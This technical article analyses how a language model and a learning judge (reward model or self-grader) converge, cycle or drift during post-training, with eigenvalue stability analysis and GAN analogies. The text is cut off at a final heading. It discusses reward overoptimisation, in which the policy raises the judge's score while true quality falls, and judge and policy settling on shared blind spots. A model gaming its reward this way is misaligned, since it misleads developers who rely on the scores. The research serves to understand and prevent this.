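# Training a language model against a judge that learns alongside it: when the pair converges, cycles or drifts

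## What changes when the judge learns too

Language models like those behind chat assistants first learn to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, the model writes answers to prompts, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judge may be a separate neural network, a language model with grading instructions, or the same model in a grading role. In the simplest setup the judge stays fixed for the whole run, but in many others it changes, either because developers retrain it on the model's latest answers or because it shares the model's weights. The model's own behaviour then helps change the objective it is trained on. Some of these pairs converge, some cycle back to earlier behaviour, and some drift together towards answers that score well but are worth little.

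The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *judge* is whatever scores the policy's answers. *True quality* is what the designers want from an answer, measured independently of the training of both policy and judge, for instance by a panel of readers whose verdicts never enter the training data. Training is a *coupled loop* when the policy's updates depend on the judge and the judge's updates depend on the policy.

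### Training against a fixed judge

Most current methods descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. That model then writes two answers to each prompt, human labellers mark the better one, and developers fit a *reward model* $r(x,y)$, a network that outputs one number per answer, to these comparisons. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the last phase a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

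$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the policy from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ where it started, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves some variety, since without it the policy may put all its probability on one high-scoring answer.

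Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and uses the policy itself as one. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rearranging this shows that every policy implies a reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put the implied reward into the reward model's loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. With a fixed set of comparisons, DPO minimises one fixed loss. It becomes a coupled loop once the current policy writes or grades new comparisons for the next round.

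A fixed judge has a well-known weakness, *overoptimisation*: the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The classic measurements are from 2022, on models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the authors trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the small models and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

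$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{R}\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{R}$ are constants fitted to the runs ($\beta_{R}$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight $\beta$). A little calculus puts the peak at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta_{R}-1)$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{R}$ and so a later and higher peak. Policy size mattered less than one might guess: policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance.

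Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without changing the curve, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had more success using several reward models at once, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five on the same data with different random seeds and rewarded the policy by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under PPO this reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model they needed a weight twenty times larger, which clearly reduced performance. Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that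 the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

How far a policy can usefully go depends on how many comparisons stand behind the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread $s$, that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

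$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that a given prompt makes relevant. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters matched the predicted shape closely. Because $M$ enters through a logarithm, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about a tenth, constants aside. The proof assumes, however, that the pairs to be labelled were chosen without any information about which answers are good. A loop that collects labels on answers from a policy it has already improved breaks that assumption, so the ceiling need not hold.

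### Why developers retrain the judge

The usual reason for retraining the judge is that optimisation moves the policy away from the answers the judge learned from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the reward model learns from answers written by the starting policy, but by the end of the run it must score answers from a policy that writes differently. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may treat length as quality at any length, and the policy will find lengths at which longer answers are no longer better.

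The 2022 formula also gives an estimate of how much retraining the judge might help. Suppose the policy travels the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stretches, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each. Every stretch contributes $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta_{R}\log(d/k))$, and the sum exceeds the single-judge result by $\beta_{R}\,d\log k$. This calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that $\alpha$ and $\beta_{R}$ stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they noted that it must fail for large enough $k$. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires each new judge to be as reliable on the policy's new answers as the first judge was on the old ones. That is plausible when the judge is trained on fresh human labels, but there is no similar reason to expect it when the judge learns from the policy's own opinion.

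A more ambitious reason to update the judge is to let it improve along with the policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argued that a frozen reward model cannot get better during training, and that one built on human preferences may be limited by human ability. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), accepts the case for updating the judge but warns that the judge and policy can settle on shared blind spots if they adapt to each other without outside grounding. Which account fits a given run depends on where the judge's new information comes from.

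### The loop as two updates

Write $\pi_t$ for the policy and $J_t$ for the judge after round $t$. The whole loop is then

$$\pi_{t+1}=F(\pi_t,J_t),\qquad J_{t+1}=G(\pi_t,J_t).$$

$F$ stands for the policy's training and $G$ for the judge's update. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, one application of $F$ is 6,000 steps of PPO, and one application of $G$ is a new set of comparisons plus a full retraining of the reward model. In other systems, each is a single gradient step. If developers retrain the judge from the same starting weights every time and keep the old comparisons, only the comparisons carry over, so $J$ has to stand for the judge together with its data. Some loops update the policy before the judge, so $G$ receives $\pi_{t+1}$ instead of $\pi_t$. The order can affect stability, but the definitions below don't depend on it.

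With a fixed judge, $G$ returns $J_t$, and training optimizes the same objective throughout. In a coupled loop, the objective changes between steps, so a change that raised the score under $J_t$ may lower it under $J_{t+1}$. The loop as a whole may not improve any single quantity. The judge's average score cannot be such a quantity, because scores from round 3 and round 30 come from different judges.

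A *resting point* is a pair $(\pi^*,J^*)$ that both updates leave unchanged: $\pi^*=F(\pi^*,J^*)$ and $J^*=G(\pi^*,J^*)$. A reward model is also at rest for practical purposes if its scores shift only by the same amount for every response to a given prompt, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift doesn't change the best policy. *Convergence* means approaching a resting point. We can often tell from the eigenvalues of the linearised updates whether a loop that starts near a resting point will converge to it.

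*Cycling* means that the pair keeps returning to earlier behaviour without settling. For example, a judge may learn to mark down long answers because the policy has become wordy, then learn to mark down short ones once the policy has become terse. Developers normally ship the *last iterate*, the final model of the run, so in a cycling run its quality depends on where in the cycle they stopped. *Drift* means that the policy and judge move slowly together away from true quality, with nothing to bring them back. *Collapse* means that the policy quickly falls into repeating a few outputs that the judge scores highly.

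Convergence alone doesn't show whether the policy's answers are actually good. If a judge scores each answer by how many of the policy's other attempts agree with it, a policy that always answers 17 to a sum whose result is 19 gets the maximum score. Updating the policy or the judge then changes nothing, so the pair has converged on a wrong answer. Collapse often ends at a point like this. A pair can also cycle for the whole run while every policy in the cycle is better than the one it started from.

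### What the judge learns from

The source of the judge's information largely determines whether judge and policy work together or against each other, so it is a useful way to sort coupled loops. There are four sources, (a) to (d), and a closely related case, (e), in which the objective changes even though no judge does.

| Type | What the judge learns from | In one line | How judge and policy pull |
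|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The policy's own confidence or votes | $J_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, or the share of sampled answers that agree with $y$ | Same direction |
| (b) | The policy's own written verdicts | $J_t(x,y)=$ average grade that $\pi_t$ writes for $y$ | Mostly the same direction |
| (c) | Outside labels on the policy's new answers | $J_{t+1}=\arg\min_J\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[-\log\sigma(J(x,y_w)-J(x,y_l))]$ | Judge follows an outside target |
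| (d) | The contrast between policy answers and human examples | $J_{t+1}=\arg\max_J\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{human}}[\log J]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\log(1-J)]$ | Opposite directions |
| (e) | Nothing: a fixed preference rule $P$, with the policy playing itself | $J_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}[P(y\succ y'\mid x)]$ | Policy and its opponent pull in opposite directions |

In loops of type (a), the policy is also the judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy and the KL penalty ties each new policy to the previous one. If every round solves its objective exactly, then $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts out twice as probable as its rival is 4 times as probable after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. Nothing limits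 how far judge and policy reinforce each other, so the answer that was most probable at the start wins, and whether it is correct depends entirely on the initial model.

In type (b), the policy's score comes from a judgment expressed in language. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the cycle that Yuan and colleagues introduced: the model writes several answers, grades them itself, turns the grades into pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and trains on the pairs. $G$ is often not a separate step here, because the judge for the next round is the new policy with a grading prompt, and so it changes as a side effect of training on answers. The judge mostly shifts in the same direction as the policy, since a model tends to grade highly what it has just learned to write. The link is looser than in type (a), though, because a model can give a low grade to an answer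 it was likely to write.

In type (c), the judge learns from *outside labels*, which are verdicts that come from neither policy nor judge, such as human comparisons, test results or reference answers. In the formula, $y_w$ is the answer that the outside source preferred and $y_l$ the one it rejected. The algorithm of Wolf and colleagues is a simple example. In each round, the previous round's policy writes two answers per prompt, and a gold reward model, standing in for human labellers, picks the better one. Developers then retrain the reward model on these comparisons and train the policy against it. The policy determines which answers the labellers see but not how they judge them. The judge can go wrong by lagging behind the policy, because the comparisons describe the previous round's policy.

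Type (d) needs no preferences. The judge estimates the probability that a human wrote the answer, and the policy is trained to raise that estimate. Whenever the policy succeeds, the judge has made an error that its next update is meant to correct.

In type (e), the rule $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, stays fixed throughout the run. The policy's reward is its win rate against samples from a policy like itself, so the score of a given answer changes as the opponent changes. The natural target is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, which Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work on learning from comparisons, call a von Neumann winner. If the rule treats both sides alike, the policy's average win rate against itself is always exactly one half, so a flat reward curve doesn't show whether the policy is improving. If a single hidden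 score lies behind the rule, as in the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a higher score does better against every opponent, and the changing opponent does little harm. It can cause problems when the preferences are circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

These structures suggest which failure to look for first. When the judge's and policy's updates favor the same outputs, nothing in the loop corrects a shared mistake, so drift and collapse are the likely failures. When their updates oppose each other, a mistake triggers a response, which may overshoot and start a cycle. An outside target can correct the judge if the labels are good and arrive fast enough. These expectations are based on the form of the updates, and they are less clear-cut in real systems that mix the structures, for example by using a model's own grades between rounds of human labelling.

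### The nearest well-studied relative

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks, first developed to produce images. A *generator* turns random noise into samples, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a given sample is real. The discriminator trains to tell real data from the generator's output, while the generator trains to make its output pass as real. In the simplest version, the discriminator $D$ maximises $\mathbb{E}[\log D(\text{real})]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(\text{generated}))]$ and the generator minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. If both networks are flexible enough, the game has an equilibrium in which the generated samples follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs one half everywhere. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the generator as learning by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", with a reward that shifts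 because the discriminator learns in response to the generator. That is a coupled loop, and type (d) is the same game with answers in place of images. The other types resemble GANs less closely, but their objectives also depend on a second learner, which is what makes GANs hard to train. No other system with that feature has a comparable record of theory and failed runs.

The tutorial reports that the game converges if training can adjust the two players' functions directly, but that this result does not carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts their weights instead and so loses the convexity that the proof needs. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a recent taxonomy of optimisation problems, still describes the usual training procedures as practical methods that do not solve the game exactly.

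Differences between GANs and language models limit how far results about GANs apply here. A GAN generator receives the gradient of the discriminator's output, which gives the direction in which to change each sample. A language model outputs discrete tokens, which have no such gradient, so under reinforcement learning the policy learns only from the scores of the answers it sampled, and its updates are noisier. A GAN generator also normally starts from random weights, whereas the policy starts as a competent language model, and the KL penalty can keep it close to that model throughout the run.

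## Testing whether a resting point is stable

A test from research on GANs applies to any smooth coupled loop with a resting point. It uses the update rules to work out whether the policy and judge, if moved slightly away from that point, would return to it over later rounds, move further away or circle it.

### The local test

Let $z$ stand for all the weights of policy and judge together, and write one round of training as $z_{t+1}=H(z_t)$, so that a resting point satisfies $z^*=H(z^*)$. For a small displacement $e_t=z_t-z^*$, a first-order approximation gives

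$$e_{t+1}\approx M e_t,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}\partial\theta'/\partial\theta & \partial\theta'/\partial\psi\\ \partial\psi'/\partial\theta & \partial\psi'/\partial\psi\end{pmatrix}.$$

$\theta$ are the policy's weights, $\psi$ are the judge's, and a prime marks the value after the round. $M$ is the Jacobian matrix of the loop. Its diagonal blocks describe how each learner responds to its own displacement, and its off-diagonal blocks describe how each responds to the other's.

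An eigenvector of $M$ is a direction that $M$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. If every $\lambda$ has absolute value below 1, the loop converges from any start close enough to the resting point. If any $\lambda$ has absolute value above 1, the loop generally moves away. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation, so the policy and judge circle the resting point as they approach or leave it.

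When a round is a single small gradient step, $H(z)=z+h\,v(z)$ with learning rate $h$, the eigenvalues are $\lambda=1+h\mu$, where $\mu$ ranges over the eigenvalues of $A$, the Jacobian of $v$. As $h$ shrinks, the loop follows the differential equation $\dot z=v(z)$, and the real parts of the $\mu$ determine whether the resting point is stable.

| Eigenvalues $\mu$ of $A$ | Behaviour near the resting point |
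|---|---|
| All real parts negative | Convergence, in a spiral if the eigenvalues are complex |
| At least one positive real part | Departure |
| A purely imaginary pair | Cycling in the linear approximation; terms it leaves out may damp or amplify the cycle |
| A zero eigenvalue | No restoring force in one direction; usually a line of resting points, along which the pair can drift |

Eigenvalues with negative real parts guarantee convergence only if the learning rate is small enough. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows that for an eigenvalue $\mu=-p+iq$, the learning rate $h$ must satisfy $h<2p/(p^2+q^2)$. With strong rotation and weak damping, say $q=1$ and $p=0.01$, the limit is about 0.02, compared with 1 when $p=q=1$.

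Zero eigenvalues are almost unavoidable in neural networks because many weight settings compute the same function. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, treat such zeros as harmless when they correspond to a subspace of resting points and all other eigenvalues have negative real parts. In their setting, every point in that subspace gives the same generated distribution. A zero eigenvalue matters for drift when moving in the corresponding direction changes the policy's answers.

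The same test works for loops with long rounds. Suppose developers train the policy almost to its optimum against each judge, then retrain the judge from scratch on the new policy's answers. Each side then depends only on the latest state of the other. If shifting the answer length that the judge scores highest by one word shifts the next policy's answer length by $p$ words, and shifting the policy's answer length by one word shifts the next judge's top-scoring length by $q$ words, a full round multiplies any small displacement from the resting point by $pq$. The loop converges if $pq$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. If $pq$ is below $-1$, the displacement switches sides and grows each round, and if $pq$ is above $1$, it grows in the same direction.

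$M$ is too large to write out for a language model with billions of weights. Simplified models track a single feature of the answers, such as their length, using one number for the language model and one for the judge. These can be solved completely, and the solutions show where each kind of eigenvalue comes from.

### Judge and policy pulling in opposite directions

Let $x$ be how much longer the policy's answers are than human ones, and $y$ the penalty that the judge attaches to each unit of extra length (a negative $y$ is a bonus). This judge learns to tell the policy's answers from human ones, so it raises $y$ whenever $x$ is positive. The policy shortens its answers whenever $y$ is positive. Both rules come from one function, $f(x,y)=xy$, which the policy's updates lower and the judge's updates raise:

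$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,x_t.$$

The only resting point is $x=y=0$, and the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues $\pm i$. In continuous time $x^2+y^2$ never changes, so the pair circles for ever. At the moment when the answers reach human length, the judge has stopped changing its penalty, but the penalty is at its largest, and the policy goes on shortening.

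With real steps the result is worse. Squaring and adding the two updates gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

With a learning rate of $h=0.1$, each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and by a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps. A full turn around the resting point takes about 63 steps. Reducing the learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The distance grows by about 37% per turn at $h=0.1$ and by about 3% at $h=0.01$.

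If the judge updates after the policy and uses its new value, so that $y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,x_{t+1}$, the growth disappears. The two eigenvalues of $M$ then multiply to exactly 1, and the quantity $x^2-hxy+y^2$ stays constant. The pair still never settles, but keeps moving around a closed orbit whose long axis is about 5% longer than its short one at $h=0.1$.

What makes it settle is damping. Let the judge's penalty decay towards zero at rate $\gamma$, as weight decay would make it do:

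$$y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,(x_t-\gamma y_t).$$

The continuous-time eigenvalues become $-\gamma/2\pm\sqrt{\gamma^2/4-1}$, with negative real parts for any positive $\gamma$. With finite simultaneous steps, the eigenvalues of $M$ have absolute value $\sqrt{1-h\gamma+h^2}$ as long as they are complex. The decay has to outweigh the growth that the finite steps cause, which in this example means $\gamma>h$. With a decay of 0.2 and a step of 0.1, the absolute value is $\sqrt{0.99}$, so the distance shrinks by about 0.5% a step. If the updates alternate, the absolute value is $\sqrt{1-h\gamma}$ and any positive decay is enough.

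Convergence is fastest at $\gamma=2$, where the rotation vanishes. Much stronger decay slows it down, because the judge barely reacts to the policy and so gives it only a small gradient. In continuous time, the pair comes to rest no faster with a decay of about 10 than with a decay of 0.2. Weight decay also leaves the resting point unchanged in this example only because the judge's correct value there is zero. A reward model that should prefer some answers to others has a nonzero correct value, so decay towards zero would move its resting point.

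Unequal learning rates don't provide damping by themselves. If the policy moves at rate $a$ and the judge at rate $b$, so that $\dot x=-ay$ and $\dot y=bx$, the eigenvalues are $\pm i\sqrt{ab}$, still purely imaginary. The pair conserves $bx^2+ay^2$ and follows an ellipse instead of a circle. Without another source of damping, a faster judge only changes the shape of the cycle and shortens its period. With the decay included, the real part of the eigenvalues is $-b\gamma/2$ while they are complex, so a faster judge speeds up convergence in that range.

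### Judge and policy pulling in the same direction

The second model is an illustration made up for the purpose, not a published result. Let $x$ be the typical length of the policy's answers and $y$ the length that the judge favours. The policy moves towards the judge's favourite length at rate $a$. The judge, which learns from the policy's answers, moves towards the policy at rate $b$:

$$\dot x=a(y-x),\qquad \dot y=b(x-y).$$

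The eigenvalues are 0 and $-(a+b)$. The negative one closes the gap between judge and policy. The zero belongs to the direction in which both lengths change together, since the updates depend only on the difference between them. Multiplying the first equation by $b$, the second by $a$ and adding shows that $bx+ay$ never changes, so the pair settles at

$$x=y=\frac{b\,x_0+a\,y_0}{a+b}.$$

Suppose the best length is 200 words, the policy starts at 250, the judge starts by favouring 400, and $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$ per round. The gap shrinks by 30% a round, and both end at 350 words. If the rates were swapped, both would end at 300. The slower learner's starting point has more influence on the final length, and the best length has none. Someone who tracked only the agreement between policy and judge would see a well-behaved run that converged quickly.

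So far the pair has always stopped, even if at an arbitrary point. A small persistent bias keeps it moving. If the judge always favours answers $\delta$ words longer than the policy's current ones, the policy's length and the judge's preferred length both eventually rise by $ab\,\delta/(a+b)$ per round, without limit. For $\delta=15$ and the original rates, this is one word per round, and the gap between the two lengths stays at 5 words. Random errors in the updates also accumulate as a random walk along this line, because nothing cancels them.

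Now give the judge a pull of strength $c$ towards the true best length $T$, standing for outside labels:

$$\dot y=b(x-y)+c(T-y).$$

The two eigenvalues multiply to $ac$ and add up to $-(a+b+c)$, so both are negative, and the line of resting points shrinks to the single point $x=y=T$. A weak pull reduces the error slowly, taking about 105 rounds to halve it at $c=0.01$, compared with about 12 at $c=0.1$. The bias $\delta$ now leaves a lasting error of $b\delta/c$ instead of causing endless drift. That error is 150 words at $c=0.01$ and 15 at $c=0.1$. Its size depends on how strong the outside labels are relative to how strongly the judge follows the policy.

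A KL penalty adds a similar pull on the policy, but toward the reference model. It too removes the zero eigenvalue, so without outside labels the pair settles at the reference model's length, whether or not that length is good.

Loops of type (a) can be less stable than this. With the log-probability reward that Fu and colleagues analyse, the point where two answers are equally likely has eigenvalue $1+1/\beta$. This is above 1, so the pair collapses towards one answer instead of drifting.

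A recent method for language models has the same algebra as the agreeing pair. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replace the fixed reference model in the KL penalty with a moving average of the policy's own weights. The penalty pulls the policy towards this average, and the average follows the policy. They assume that the reward gradient and the curvature of the KL divergence change very slowly, and find that each step multiplies the lag between the two by

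$$\chi=\eta-\alpha\beta\lambda_F.$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight the average gives to its own past, $\alpha$ the learning rate, $\beta$ the penalty weight and $\lambda_F$ the curvature in a given direction. The lag is stable if $\alpha\beta\lambda_F<1+\eta$ in every direction, and it oscillates as it shrinks if $\alpha\beta\lambda_F$ lies between $\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Writing $a=\alpha\beta\lambda_F$ and $b=1-\eta$ turns $\chi$ into $1-a-b$, the factor that multiplies the gap at each step in the illustration. The other eigenvalue of their system is 1, the discrete-time counterpart of a zero eigenvalue in continuous time. The stability condition therefore keeps the policy and the average together, but the reward has to restrict where they go.

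### When GANs converge

Mescheder and colleagues turned the opposed example into an actual GAN, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope $\psi$. The objective is $f(\psi\theta)$ plus a constant, where $f$ is the loss function, $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$ in the original GAN. The eigenvalues at the resting point are $\pm f'(0)\,i$, which is $\pm i/2$ for the original loss. Simultaneous steps move away from the resting point from every start and at every learning rate. Alternating steps produced stable cycles. Neither taking several discriminator steps for each generator step nor using separate learning rates for the two damped the cycle.

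Their explanation is that nothing in this game pushes the discriminator towards a flat line. Even when the generator sits exactly on the data, a sloping discriminator classifies the data no worse than a flat one, so it keeps its slope and drives the generator off again. They fix this with a penalty on the squared slope, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, which gives the eigenvalues

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}.$$

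That is the judge decay from the two-number model, and the rotation disappears at $\gamma=2|f'(0)|$. Adding Gaussian noise to the samples has a similar effect.

"Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?" proves that, for general GANs, simultaneous and alternating gradient steps both converge at an exponential rate or faster if the discriminator's loss includes a penalty on its gradient at either the real or the generated samples. The theorem requires small learning rates, a start near the resting point, and a generator that can reproduce the data distribution exactly. The loss function $f$ must satisfy $f'(0)\neq0$ and $f''(0)<0$, and the discriminator must be able to detect whenever the generator departs from the data. In image experiments, including one on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training was stable with the penalty, but without it the generator soon produced only a narrow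 range of images.

Nagarajan and Kolter had shown a year earlier that some GANs converge locally without any penalty. With the judge's weights listed first, the matrix at their resting point is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-Q&P\\-P^{\top}&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$Q$ is the curvature of the judge's own loss, and $P$ describes the coupling. The two coupling blocks are equal and opposite, so they contribute only rotation. The policy's own block is zero because all policies do equally well against a judge that gives every sample the same score. All the damping comes from $Q$ and reaches the policy only through $P$. If the policy can change in a way the judge doesn't respond to, such as by varying a feature of the answers that the judge can't detect, a zero eigenvalue remains in that direction, and even an opposed loop can drift along it.

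This theorem's conditions resemble those of the penalty result, but it also requires every generator near the resting point to produce samples in exactly the same region as the data. The Dirac-GAN breaks this condition because any movement of its single point takes it off the data. Images probably break it too, because they fill only a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives some probability to every string of tokens, so small weight changes don't alter the set of answers it can write. But human writers never produce most of those strings, so it would be optimistic to assume the condition holds.

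The Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant, uses $f(t)=t$. This loss has no curvature, so $Q$ is zero, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that training can cycle indefinitely. They add damping on the generator's side instead, by penalizing the generator for the size of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its own weights. In the two-number model this penalty is proportional to $x^2$, so it pulls the policy back directly. Under suitable conditions, it makes the Wasserstein GAN locally stable too.

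### What a faster judge can do

The best-known convergence theorem for separate learning rates is in Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It applies an older result on stochastic approximation to a judge with learning rate $b_n$ and a policy with learning rate $a_n$ at step $n$. The updates converge with probability 1 to a local Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither side can improve its own objective by a small change on its own, under these conditions:

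- Both gradients change smoothly, and all weights stay bounded.
- The sampling noise averages out to zero and has bounded variance.
- Both learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that each sums to infinity but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- The ratio $a_n/b_n$ goes to zero, so that the policy becomes arbitrarily slow relative to the judge.
- For every fixed policy, the judge settles at a stable point that varies smoothly with the policy, and the policy in turn settles when it trains against that moving point.

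The damped two-number model shows why this works. A very fast judge reaches $y=x/\gamma$ before the policy moves noticeably. The policy then follows $\dot x=-a\,x/\gamma$, which is ordinary descent without rotation. Without decay, a fixed positive $x$ makes $y$ grow forever, so the judge never settles and the last condition fails. The Dirac-GAN fails it for the same reason. Heusel and colleagues point out that weight decay can make the condition hold.

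The theorem doesn't need the two losses to be opposites, so it could in principle cover a reward model that learns from outside labels. Such a model has a well-defined best fit for each policy if its training includes some regularisation. The theorem doesn't cover a judge that shares the policy's weights, because the two can't learn at separate speeds. Practical runs also keep the ratio of learning rates fixed instead of letting it go to zero, as the theorem requires. For equal rates, according to Heusel and colleagues, one can prove only that the updates return infinitely often to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

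Later work removed the need for a vanishing ratio. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves that a resting point of a zero-sum game is stable for all judge-to-policy speed ratios above some finite value $\tau^*$ if and only if it is a strict local minmax equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, the judge's reply is strictly better than any nearby reply, and the policy's choice is strictly better than any nearby choice once the judge's reply to each is taken into account. Other resting points become unstable when the judge is fast enough.

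A small change to the two-number model shows the threshold. Take

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac12 x^2+xy-\tfrac14 y^2,$$

with the policy lowering $f$ at speed 1 and the judge raising it at speed $\tau$. If the judge stands still at $y=0$, the policy can lower $f$ by moving away from zero in either direction. When the judge replies with its best value, $y=2x$, the function becomes $\tfrac12x^2$, which is lowest at zero. The eigenvalues of $A$ add up to $1-\tau/2$ and multiply to $\tau/2$, so the resting point is stable exactly when $\tau>2$. A judge less than twice as fast as the policy arrives too late to hold it in place.

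### Looking one step ahead

Another family of methods changes the update rule and leaves the objective alone. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, use the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. If $g_t$ is the direction that either player would normally take, the optimistic update is

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+2h\,g_t-h\,g_{t-1}.$$

The extragradient method has a similar effect but needs a second gradient per step. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original position. The eigenvalues of the different schemes for $f=xy$ with a step of 0.1 are as follows.

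| Update | Factor per step | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.005 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1 | about 1 |
| Simultaneous, judge decay 0.2 | 0.995 | about 0.6 |
| Alternating, judge decay 0.2 | 0.990 | about 0.4 |
| Optimistic | 0.995 | about 0.6 |
| Extragradient | 0.995 | about 0.6 |

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the last iterate of optimistic training converges in bilinear games $x^{\top}By$, with vectors $x$ and $y$, where ordinary gradient steps can diverge. Older guarantees for games that are convex for one player and concave for the other covered only the average of all models produced during training, which is of little use for neural networks. *Interaction Matters* (2018) shows that convergence is exponential if $B$ is square and has full rank. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extends last-iterate convergence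 of extragradient-type steps to problems it calls coherent, roughly those in which the joint update never points away from the solution.

Daskalakis and colleagues found that gradient descent cycled even when a Wasserstein GAN had only to learn the mean of a normal distribution. Momentum, extra discriminator steps and a gradient penalty narrowed the cycle but didn't remove it, whereas optimistic steps converged. This is consistent with the penalty results of Mescheder and colleagues, because the penalty in this test doesn't push the gradient toward zero, and they also found that it fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN.

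Looking ahead has two weaknesses for language models. First, its guarantees mostly assume exact gradients, but policy gradients estimated from sampled answers are noisy. Optimistic steps still worked in the simple test with batches of reasonable size, but Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) note in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that noise can undo convergence even in bilinear games without countermeasures such as variance reduction. Second, looking ahead doesn't help with drift. In a direction with $\mu=0$, both methods give a factor of exactly 1, the same as ordinary gradient steps, because there is no change in the gradient to anticipate.

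### Where the local test misleads

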